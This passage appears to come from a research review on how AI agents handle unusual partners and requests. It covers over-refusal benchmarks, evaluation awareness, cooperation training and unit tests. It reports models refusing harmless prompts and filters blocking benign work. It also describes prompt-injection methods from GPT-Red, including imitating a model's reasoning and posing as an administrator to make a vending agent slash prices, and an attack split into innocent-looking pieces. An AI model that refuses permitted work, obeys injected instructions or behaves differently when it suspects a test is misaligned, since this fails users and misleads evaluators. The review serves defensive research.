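| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
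| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

Current models have nearly solved the oldest test but still refuse many prompts in the newer ones. The newer prompts are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users will see far fewer refusals. Some of the prompts are also debatable, so refusing them may be reasonable.

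Fewer false refusals can mean more help for people with bad intentions. Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate was about 12 percentage points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's on each of the two harder sets of harmless prompts, but it was also between 3 and 10 points lower on three sets of harmful prompts. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm is possible and how likely hostility is.

Some providers also run a separate filter that can block a request before the model answers. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Opus 5's filter blocked 17.4 percent of prompts and the model refused another 6.2 percent, so the filter caused nearly three quarters of the failures. A person can explain themselves to a model that refuses, but Jordan points out that nothing they say in the conversation can reverse a block by the filter.

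Refusals are hard to count accurately. A program Jordan used to search for typical refusal phrases flagged GPT-5 mini as refusing 32.8 percent of all prompts, including harmful ones, while the judges found 20.9 percent. The model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. The same program undercounted refusals by Opus 5, which words them more conversationally. A model could also get a low count by answering everything, so *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biology research questions, includes 15 extra prompts that a well-behaved model should refuse at least 95 percent of the time.

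Developers' own figures are much lower. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model refused none of the harmless test requests on sensitive subjects when it ran without extra instructions, and 0.34 percent with the instructions used in Anthropic's chat app. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rates in the comparison, at 0.59 and 1.54 percent respectively. The requests were not designed to provoke refusals, and Anthropic ran the tests without the filters it adds for the public.

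Much of Fable's over-suspicion comes from its filters. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that these cautious filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5 percent of sessions. In a bug report quoted in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, one user complained that the filter fired in a session where the only message was "hello!" A weaker model then answered, which is a much milder penalty than a refusal, though the user wasn't told about the switch.

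*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still barred work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve both medicine and weapons. The size of the cut suggests that the original filter was stopping a lot of harmless work for little benefit, but outsiders can't be sure without knowing how many dangerous requests each version catches.

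In cybersecurity, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. Its filters block less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. That caution is defensible where a single successful attack could do enormous damage, but it would be much harder to defend for a shop agent whose worst mistake might be giving a refund it shouldn't have.

### "This must be a test"

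An agent can also decide that an odd situation isn't real. It then doubts that the other person needs anything, rather than doubting their intentions. Language models have some reason to suspect a test, because developers test them with invented emergencies, fake companies and simulated customers.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked the models questions such as whether an interaction came from someone with a genuine need. The main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

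The models were much less reliable about any single session. In a separate comparison using real coding sessions, they answered "test" 41 percent of the time when the assistant was Claude and 60 percent when it was Gemini. The wording of the question may have prompted that answer, so these figures do not estimate how often a model reaches this conclusion unprompted. They do show that a model asked whether a session is a test will often mistake real people for one.

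Models also raise the possibility themselves. Developers look for this in a model's written reasoning:

- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded "verbalized metagaming," and lists evaluation awareness among the reasons to treat its alignment results with care. According to Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.
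- Anthropic found that early in the final stage of training, the model behind Fable 5.1 mentioned a grader in most long coding tasks, although the instructions had not. In training exercises about alignment, the rate was around 5 percent by the end.
- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam states that it is in a test during evaluations and during real use. Outside the tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, the two rates were similar. Real use therefore has a background rate too, which means that Beam sometimes takes real users for testers.

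A model may distinguish tests from real use even when it doesn't mention a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in each of six models with public weights, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity.

Suppose a deployed agent recognizes 85 percent of tests and wrongly flags 15 percent of real sessions, and that one session in 1,000 is a test. These figures are invented, but they would describe a good detector. Out of 100,000 sessions, the agent correctly flags 85 tests and wrongly flags 14,985 real sessions. When it concludes "this must be a test," it is wrong more than 99 percent of the time. In a laboratory, where nearly every session is a test, the same conclusion would nearly always be right. An agent that can't tell whether it is in a laboratory or deployed therefore doesn't know how likely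 its conclusion is to be wrong.

Even if an agent could detect tests more reliably, concluding that it was in one wouldn't be a good reason to behave differently. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is testing it, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. In the first case, evaluators approve an agent that will act differently in use. In the second, if the agent is wrong about being in a simulation, it harms a real person. If the agent treats the situation as real and it turns out to be a test, the evaluators learn what they wanted to know. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it.

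Drastic responses are an exception to this reasoning. An agent that reports a staged crime to the real police does harm because it took the scene as real. But it would do similar harm if it misunderstood a joke or a novelist's question, so it always needs strong evidence before making a report. As with other odd behavior, it should prefer an action that would be acceptable whether or not the situation is real.

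An agent may mention its suspicion where that helps, for example in a log that its developers read. Telling a user is riskier, because someone who has just described a strange symptom or a frightening neighbor may hear "this looks like a test" as an accusation of lying.

### Who bears the false alarms

Security engineers have long favored distrust by default. In a 1975 paper, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that a computer system deny access unless it has been explicitly granted. By the same rule, a stranger has to earn an agent's trust before the agent does anything risky. An attacker can keep trying, and the defender may not survive one failure, whereas a wrongly refused customer can usually go elsewhere.

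Outside tests of Fable 5.1 support part of this argument. In ten sessions that Anthropic describes, the security firm Trajectory Labs split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Fable 5.1 helped with the pieces, and in four sessions the testers got a working attack after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. But none of the requests looked odd, so an agent wary only of odd behavior would have missed the attack too.

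One argument against distrusting odd behavior by default is that some people may seem odd to an agent every day. A child, a person with dementia, someone with a speech impairment or someone writing in a second language may regularly depart from what the agent has learned to expect. An average false-alarm rate can hide how often such people are wrongly flagged. Suppose an agent wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless interactions overall, but 30 percent of those with a group that makes up one in 20 users. The rate for everyone else is then only about 0.5 percent. Over ten interactions, 97 percent of the group would be wrongly flagged at least once, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. People in the group may also find it hardest to explain themselves or to find another service.

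This argument rests on arithmetic, and there is little direct evidence for it. The closest comes from *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which added descriptions of people's social backgrounds to harmless language tasks and counted how often models refused. One mid-sized Gemma 2 model refused 7.7 percent of the time when judging politeness and 13.2 percent when judging offensiveness. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than older ones, but newer Gemma models refused more, so new versions don't reliably fix the problem. All of these are older models by now, and describing a person in a prompt is a poor substitute for how that person actually writes or speaks.

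The larger test sets can't fill the gap because they classify requests, not the people making them. Anthropic's 0.34 percent refusal rate for its chat app combines results from seven languages. If the prompts were evenly divided and every refusal were in one language, the rate for speakers of that language would be about 2.4 percent. A test in fluent Korean also doesn't show how the model treats a Korean speaker who writes in uncertain English.

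Some remedies shift the burden instead of removing it. Organizations doing beneficial work in security or biomedicine can apply for a version of Claude with looser safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. This helps a hospital laboratory far more than it helps a student or a self-taught security researcher with no institution to vouch for them.

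The cases for and against distrust are easier to reconcile if agents distrust actions rather than people. A rule that nobody can move more than $100 without the owner's approval protects against thieves and burdens a confused customer no more than anyone else. The burden of a rule against answering people who write strangely falls almost entirely on those who can't write any other way, and a thief can avoid it by writing normally. Distrust by default is therefore a sound policy for permissions but a poor one for deciding whom to answer. Filters for the most dangerous subjects will still catch some harmless people, who need a quick way to reach someone who can overrule the filter.

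## Which training methods make agents steadier, and at what price?

Permissions and filters limit the damage when an agent misjudges someone. Training can make these mistakes less common, because an agent that has practiced with slow, clumsy and stubborn partners is less likely to freeze or suspect an attack when it meets one. Developers either vary the partners an agent practices with or train an opponent to find the agent's weaknesses. Neither approach prepares an agent for everything, and some versions make it worse at its ordinary tasks.

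### Practice with a whole population

Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in 2021 as a way to prepare agents for human partners without recording any humans. Many later methods build on it, including the one that Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) present in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. The recipe has four steps:

1. Train several agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they settle into different habits.
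2. Save a copy of each agent early in its training, another in the middle and another at the end.
3. Freeze all the copies.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this collection.

If $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection and $S(\pi, \pi_p)$ is the score that the new agent $\pi$ earns with partner $\pi_p$, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_p \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[S(\pi, \pi_p)\big].$$

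The half-trained copies stand in for people who are still learning the game. A beginner may wander off with an onion, and an agent that has only practiced with experts has never had to work around that. Freezing the partners leaves all the adapting to the new agent. If they kept learning, they would adapt to it too, and the group could develop another private code.

Half-trained agents are odd stand-ins for beginners, though, because their mistakes come from unfinished networks, while people make mistakes by reacting late or missing things. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) uses simulated partners with human limits instead. In its game, one player fires a lunar lander's main engine and the other fires its side thrusters. The simulated partners respond 140 to 190 milliseconds late on average and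 don't notice small changes in speed or tilt.

Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play lost 48 of 280 points when their partners came from the other methods' collections. Agents trained with the slow partners gained 63 points from the same kind of switch, but mainly because they started with the hardest partners. The two kinds of agent scored about equally when they played with the same unfamiliar partners. Training with slow partners is therefore promising but has no proven advantage, and a planned test with 100 people should be more informative.

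### Partners with a hidden reason for a detour

A population of self-play agents can still be too uniform, because every member is looking for the highest score in the same game. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, give each partner a private reason to behave differently. The program picks a situation that came up earlier in training, such as a cook standing in a certain spot, and takes points from the partner for entering it:

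$$\tilde{R} = R - \alpha \cdot \mathbb{1}[s' \in \tilde{\mathcal{S}}].$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ is the situation the partner moves into, $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}$ is the set of blocked situations and $\alpha$ is the penalty. In practice, the penalty grows gradually as the partner gets closer to a blocked situation. The partner is still rewarded for making soup, so it learns to go around. The agent in training plays the ordinary game with no information about the penalty, so it has to work with a partner that keeps taking an unexplained detour.

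Some blocks would ruin the game; for example, a partner who can't pick up a plate can't serve soup. The program therefore estimates how much each block lowers the expected score, $\Delta V$, and chooses blocks with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \Delta V}$. It starts with $\beta = 0$, which makes all blocks equally likely, and raises $\beta$ to 1 so that the most damaging blocks become rare.

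The table shows average scores in four of the Overcooked kitchens. A "stranger" is an agent trained separately by the same method.

| Kitchen | Self-play: copy | Self-play: stranger | Fictitious Co-Play: copy | Fictitious Co-Play: stranger | State blocking: copy | State blocking: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 224 | 227 | 257 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 159 | 166 | 333 | 316 |
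| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 128 | 140 | 193 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 103 | 107 | 246 | 168 |

Fictitious Co-Play made agents much better at working with strangers but much worse at working with copies of themselves. In Coordination Ring, its agents scored 159 when paired with a copy, little more than half the score of self-play agents. State blocking avoided most of this loss and often improved scores with both strangers and copies.

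These figures probably make state blocking look somewhat better than it is, because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment. Self-play results also depend on details of the setup. In Forced Coordination, self-play agents scored far less with strangers here than in Gessler and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, varying the starting positions, a much simpler remedy, also beat state blocking's 160.

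The advantage is clearer in a game where four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different one of four goals. There are 24 ways to divide up the goals. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with strangers. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 236 with strangers, and agents trained with state blocking scored 957.

Kang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In Counter Circuit, the agent's score with strangers fell from 168 to 38 when it never practiced with detouring partners, and to 69 when it practiced only with them. An agent evidently needs a good deal of ordinary play as well as practice with detouring partners. Blocking a single situation usually worked better than blocking several.

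Forty people then played with the agents. Agents trained with state blocking scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery on average. Those results are encouraging for working with partners who do the task in their own way, but every simulated partner in the method is trying to make soup, so it doesn't prepare an agent for someone with a different goal.

### New partners in a new place

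An agent that copes with strange partners may still fail when its environment changes. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a foraging game with two goals, where two players earn a reward by standing on the same goal. Fictitious Co-Play agents did well with new partners but failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by self-play in many layouts handled the move but did worse with a new partner.

Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained the partners in many automatically generated kitchens, saved copies from early, middle and late in training, and trained the final agent with those copies in equally varied kitchens. The agent also had to predict the state of the game one step ahead, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner. In the foraging game, it earned about twice as much as the many-layouts agent when both the partner and the goals were new.

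In Overcooked, agents trained with the combined method had never practiced in the five standard kitchens, but they did better there than agents trained specifically for those kitchens. The specialized agents failed almost completely in 100 other kitchens. When 73 people played in two of the standard kitchens, they scored higher with the combined-method agent than with any of the five alternatives, and found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

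The agent also learned to allow for weak partners, without being programmed to do so. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it could put its onion in the nearest pot or in another pot that needed only one more. With a well-trained partner, it used the nearest pot and left the other to the partner. With a poorly trained one, it filled the other pot itself to make sure of at least one soup, which is a sensible response to a partner whose behavior is hard to read.

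The main drawback is the amount of computing required. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, 100 times as many as in the state-blocking experiments. That is feasible in a fast simulator, but a household robot that had to practice in real homes could not complete that many.

### When the partner changes midway

Varied training produces an agent that works reasonably well with many people, but an agent can do better by working out which kind of person it has met. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a system called TALENTS that does this during play. A neural network first learns from recorded games to predict what each player will do next. TALENTS then groups similar players into a few types, and the agent practices with simulated players of each type and is told the type of each one.

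With a new partner, the agent doesn't know the type, so it keeps a weight $w_c$ for each of the $K$ types. After the partner takes an action $a$, the agent updates the weights in two steps:

$$\tilde{w}_c \propto w_c\, p_c(a)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

In the first step, a type gains weight if it gave the action a high probability, $p_c(a)$. The parameter $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. The second step takes a small share $\alpha$ of the total weight and spreads it evenly over all types. The agent then plays its best response to the type with the most weight.

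The sharing step matters when people change their minds. Suppose there are two types, each action is twice as likely under the partner's current type as under the other, and $\eta = 1$. After 100 actions by a partner of the first type, an agent that doesn't share weight has reduced the second type's weight to about one part in $10^{30}$. If the partner then switches, the second type needs another 100 actions to catch up. An agent that shares 1 percent of the weight keeps the second type at about 1 percent, so it notices the switch after seven actions.

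Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, replaced the agent's partner with a different one halfway through the game. The version without sharing earned less in the second half. They explain that its confidence in the original partner's type had grown too high for it to recover. In a study with 119 people, the full version earned higher team scores than two alternatives.

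TALENTS did badly in one kind of kitchen, where neither cook could finish a dish alone. It scored 34 points there with unfamiliar simulated partners, compared with 56 for an agent that had trained with the whole population. Many of TALENTS's practice partners were too weak to do their half of the job, so it rarely earned any reward to learn from.

Its list of types is also fixed, so when a partner behaves in a truly bizarre way, the agent treats them as the nearest type. It might mistake a man circling the kitchen with an empty plate for a slow dishwasher. The agent could use information it already has to catch such cases. If a partner's behavior is unlikely under every type, the partner is probably unlike anyone in the training data, and it would be a good time to switch to a safe default.

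### Nine rounds of attack and defense in Go

A population of training partners contains only the odd behaviors that happen to arise in training. An adversary searches for the behaviors that do the most harm, so practicing against it should fix an agent's worst weaknesses first. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) tested this idea on Go programs, which had lost to opponents that slowly encircled a loop of their stones. They examined three defenses.

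**Practice positions.** KataGo's developer had begun starting a small share of self-play games from positions containing such loops, at first 0.08 percent and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary could no longer win. But when Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary further, it found a larger, stretched loop that beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent of games, even though KataGo was searching 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary used an unrelated trick that usually beat a slightly older version searching 512 positions per move. It got KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating positions kept KataGo from taking one back.

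**Repeated attack and defense.** The researchers trained a defender against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved defender, and did this nine times. The defender played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so it wouldn't forget how to play ordinary Go. In each round, it learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the current adversary.

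The finished defender still lost to new attacks. The last adversary in the series won 42 percent of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also trained a fresh adversary not involved in the nine rounds. It used less than 5 percent as much computing as the defender and won 81 percent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, a level at which these programs are already superhuman.

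KataGo's network evaluates the board by combining information from small patches, which might explain why it misjudges large loops. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. It played about as well as the best humans when it searched long enough, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78 percent of games. The patches are therefore not the main cause, and the researchers now suspect self-play.

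Nearly all the successful attacks used a loop, but its size, its location and the stones inside it varied. A person who has learned to watch for loops can handle all these variations about equally well, but the programs apparently learned to recognize particular loops without learning the general idea.

The defenses still helped. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and the nine rounds made some new attacks depend on the defender playing quickly. The fresh adversary won 81 percent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97 percent against the undefended KataGo at 4,096. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so the defense might improve much more if varied attacks took less computing to generate.

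How much this training weakens ordinary play depends on the game. A perfect Go player would also be perfectly robust, so Go doesn't force a trade-off between strength and robustness, although each training game played from a strange position leaves one fewer for normal positions. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some ordinary strength for robustness. The simulated runner that practiced against both normal and adversarial blockers did lose some ordinary strength.

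### Why a saboteur teaches nothing

Adversarial training does not carry over directly to cooperation. An adversary in Go has to beat an opponent that is trying to win, so its victory usually exposes a mistake. A kitchen partner rewarded for the agent's failure can stand in the doorway and make the agent fail without exposing any mistake. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small game, retold here with a table and two movers who share the score.

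| | Partner takes the stairs | Partner takes the elevator | Partner drops the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes the stairs** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Agent takes the elevator** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimizes the agent's score always drops the table. The agent then gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing.

Lauffer and colleagues restrict the adversary to policies that would make sense with somebody. If $O$ is the adversary's goal, $\pi_i$ its policy and BR the set of best responses, the rule is

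$$\max_{\pi_i} O(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \text{BR}(\pi'_{-i}) \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}.$$

Taking the elevator is allowed because it is the best reply to a partner who takes the elevator, while dropping the table is ruled out because it isn't the best reply to anything. If the agent always takes the stairs, the worst partner it can now meet takes the elevator, so the agent learns to use the elevator more often. It ends up choosing each half the time, which earns 0.5 on average with any sensible partner. In a longer game, it could do better by watching which way the partner is heading.

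To enforce the rule, the researchers give the adversary a practice companion. The adversary learns only to score well with the companion, while the companion learns to teach it habits that will clash with the agent's. The adversary becomes a partner that is competent but hard for the agent to work with. In tests on several cooperative games, the method prevented sabotage and produced more robust agents than earlier approaches.

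*ROTATE* (2025) identifies a gap in this rule. A cook could be a best reply to a partner who walks clockwise and still sabotage everyone else, by working perfectly until someone walks the other way and then stopping for good. *ROTATE* therefore requires the adversary to be able to do well with some partner from every situation that comes up in training.

Another way to restrict the adversary is to limit its choice of partners. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), a generative model learns to produce cooperative partners and is then frozen. The adversary can only pick which of these partners the agent meets next. This prevents it from creating a saboteur, but it also means that training misses any weakness these partners don't expose.

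*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains an agent with a partner that, at each step, does something harmful with a small probability $p$ and otherwise cooperates. With $p$ at 2 percent, a 400-step round would contain about eight harmful actions, and the agent could still earn a reward by recovering from them. This comes closest to a real partner who occasionally makes a mistake or plays a prank. If $p$ is very small, though, the harmful actions are too rare for the agent to learn much from them.

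Researchers also disagree about how to choose hard partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) favors the partners and kitchens where the agent's score is lowest. *ROTATE* and the generative-model method use regret, which is the difference between the best score anyone could earn with a partner and the score the agent earns. With the mover who always drops the table, the best possible score and the agent's score are both −1, so the regret is zero. A program that looks for low scores would therefore keep choosing him, while one that looks for high regret would ignore him.

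You and colleagues nevertheless got better results with low scores in all five of their test kitchens, probably because the agent's partners were earlier copies of itself. Nobody had trained those copies to cause trouble, so a low score usually meant that the agent had something to learn. Regret is also hard to estimate, because it requires knowing the best possible score. Low scores are probably good enough with well-meaning partners, but adversarial partners call for regret or some other restriction.

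All these restrictions leave out some of the people an agent will meet. Some of Carroll's participants got in the cook's way on purpose, and people stand in front of driverless cars. An agent can't learn to make soup with someone who won't let it, but it can learn to step aside, do another job or call for help, provided its developers reward those things too.

### An attacker that learns alongside the model

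A language model rewarded only for resisting attacks could learn to refuse everything. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system of the same name that avoids this incentive. The system looks mainly for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Planting them is usually not permitted behavior, but resisting them requires keeping track of who has the authority to give an order, the skill that Ash and Claudius lacked.

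Training goes like this:

1. The program picks a normal task for the defending model and one place where an outsider could plausibly write something, such as a single search result.
2. It gives the attacker a goal, for example to make the defender send private data to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts a message, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. The program rejects messages that break the rules of the exercise.
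4. The defender continues its task with the message in place. It earns its reward by ignoring the attack and finishing the task, and the attacker earns one if the attack works.
5. Both models learn from the result.

The researchers trained the attacker against many defenders because, with only one, it tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. Early attacks were blunt orders to ignore previous instructions. Later ones imitated the defender's private reasoning, so the defender mistook the attacker's plan for its own earlier decision. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training.

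Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 resisted between about half and 89 percent of attacks in categories they had kept out of its training, including the strongest attacks and the whole field of agentic coding. When GPT-Red attacked it directly and could revise its attacks, fewer than 4 percent of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also withstood every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition. It resisted 95.9 percent of attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1.

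Some of that improvement must come from other differences between the two models. A controlled experiment with a smaller model is better evidence for the method itself. In that experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became robust faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against fixed attackers.

The Go experiments suggest a stricter test, in which a new attacker trains against the finished model. Tseng's defender also beat every adversary from its own training but then lost to a new one. GPT-Red had learned by attacking models up to GPT-5.5, so its low success rate against GPT-5.6 doesn't measure how well an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would do. The human-written attacks are a fixed set, which is the easiest kind to resist.

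Other deployed agents remain vulnerable. An AI agent from Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, much like Claudius's shop. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of the machine and then, posing as a trusted administrator, got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order an item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

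The effect on ordinary usefulness is much less clear. Wallace and colleagues say they test for over-refusal, but they emphasize their robustness results. Jordan's refusal tests, which are a rough check, show no sign of a surge in refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer harmless prompts than the older GPT-5 mini on all three test sets. But the two models differ in size, and the prompts don't contain planted instructions. A better test would include a genuine but odd note, such as a file in which a colleague asks everyone to run a certain script first. A model that has learned to distrust such text might ignore the note and do the task badly without refusing anything.

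### How practice with attackers can teach suspicion

The mix of cases in training can make an agent too suspicious. Suppose half of the odd messages in training are attacks, but only 1 percent of those in real use are. The agent receives a message with features that are ten times as common in attacks as in harmless messages. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is an attack is 91 percent in training and 9 percent in real use. An agent that still relies on the training odds in real use will treat the sender of such a message as an almost certain attacker, and it will be wrong about ten times in eleven.

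Developers can correct for this by adding harmless but odd behavior to the same training and rewarding the agent for handling it well. State blocking already does this with kitchen partners whose behavior seems strange because the agent can't see the reason for it, but who are still worth cooperating with. For a language model, the equivalent would be many strange but legitimate requests, mixed with attacks that look similar. The table compares the methods on this risk and their other drawbacks. The last column is a judgment based on how each method works, because the studies mostly did not measure suspicion.

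| Method | Oddity it covers | Oddity it misses | Cost in normal performance | Risk of teaching suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | Weak partners and unfamiliar habits | Human quirks that self-play doesn't produce; new places | High in some kitchens | Low |
| **State blocking** | Detours and avoidance for a hidden reason | Partners who aren't trying to help | Little or none after tuning | Low |
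| **Varied partners and places** | New partners in new surroundings | Behavior outside both collections | Small in tests, but needs far more computing | Low |
| **Inferring the partner's type** | Familiar strategies, including sudden switches | Strategies unlike any known type | Worse where each cook depends on the other | Low unless a type is labeled hostile |
| **Repeated attack and defense** | Known attacks, and some new ones if given time to search | Fresh variations and unrelated tricks | Some practice time; possibly some ordinary skill | Harmless in Go, where every opponent wants to win; high among strangers |
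| **Restricted adversaries** | Competent but inconvenient partners | Determined sabotage | Unclear; training is more complicated | Low to moderate |
| **A learning attacker for language models** | Planted instructions and false authority | Attacks from a newly trained attacker | Unclear | High unless training includes genuine odd requests |

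## How can an agent be tested against odd behavior?

A developer who has trained an agent with detouring partners or learning attackers still has to test whether the training worked. Developers usually check the agent's average reward in simulation and run a trial with ordinary users. Both mostly measure how the agent handles common behavior, because rare behavior seldom appears in a small sample.

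### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose an agent gets through 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5 percent when

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%.$$

The developer can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1 percent, a million interactions would include 10,000 failures. To show that the agent fails at most 10 times in a million, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

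Even a trial with people assumes that they behave like the people the agent will meet later. Suppose one person in 1,000 does something odd that always makes the agent fail. The chance that nobody in a group of 300 does it is 74 percent, so the agent would probably pass the trial and then fail about 1,000 times in a million interactions. The problem would also be hard to see in the agent's average reward, since losing all reward in one interaction out of 1,000 lowers the average by only 0.1 percent.

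In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) first tried to measure robustness by having people play the cooking game Overcooked with the agents, but people varied so much that a clear result would have required a huge sample. They then borrowed the unit test from software engineering. A unit test puts a program in a chosen situation and checks whether it does the right thing, so testers can study rare situations without waiting for them to happen.

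### Unit tests for a kitchen partner

The researchers thought of situations that could confuse an agent, then turned each into concrete cases where the right response would be obvious to a person. They found more situations by watching trained agents play and by behaving oddly around them. The tests fall into three categories. In a state test, the right response is the same whoever the partner is. In a partner test, it depends on what the partner is doing at that moment. In a memory test, the agent has to have watched the partner for a while, for example to tell someone who has left the keyboard from someone who is about to move.

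| Category | Situation | Response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| **State** | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| **State** | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it on a counter |
| **State** | The agent starts in an unlikely place, or the counters are unusually full | Keep playing normally |
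| **Partner** | The partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| **Partner** | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put it down |
| **Partner** | The partner insists on delivering a soup, and the agent is in the way | Move aside |
| **Memory** | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's jobs |
| **Memory** | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's jobs |

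Knott and colleagues wrote several versions of each situation, slightly varying where the players and objects started, because such details can change what a trained agent does. They used four new kitchens. Bottleneck has a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time, and Room is a large open space. In Center Objects, the fastest route runs through the middle, which usually has room for only one cook, and in Center Pots, the cooks have to move around pots in the middle. An agent's score was the share of 50 runs it passed.

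No trained agent scored above 65 percent. To check that the tests were fair, the researchers also tried a planner they had designed by hand. It passed 86 percent of the state tests, 95 percent of the partner tests and 75 percent of the memory tests. The planner has almost no memory, so an agent can apparently pass many of the memory tests just by doing whatever job still needs doing.

The tests also showed a much larger gap between agents than average reward did. A network trained to imitate people averaged a reward of 71.8, and a version of the planner fitted to human play averaged 77.7. On the state tests, the network scored 21 percent and the planner scored 81 percent.

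Knott and colleagues then used the tests to judge training methods. Starting practice rounds from positions in recorded human games raised agents' test scores in nearly every comparison, but their average reward stayed flat or fell. A developer who looked only at reward would have dropped the method. Practicing with 20 imitation networks improved both test scores and reward, while practicing with 20 different planners had no effect or made results worse, perhaps because the planners differed too much for the agent to learn from them. A mixture of 10 networks and 10 planners gave the highest reward, but it beat the 20 networks only because of its results on Bottleneck, and the partners used to measure reward were the same kind of mixture.

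A perfect score would not prove that an agent was safe with every partner, since the tests cover only situations the researchers thought of. A low score is more informative because it identifies a situation that the agent can't handle.

### Test cases in pairs

The method carries over to language-model agents, with one addition:

1. List the kinds of odd behavior the agent might meet, using incident reports, old conversations and the efforts of people who try to confuse it.
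2. Write concrete cases of each kind for which sensible people would agree on the right response.
3. Vary details that shouldn't matter, such as names, spelling and the order of the sentences.
4. Pair each hostile case with a harmless one that looks the same at first.

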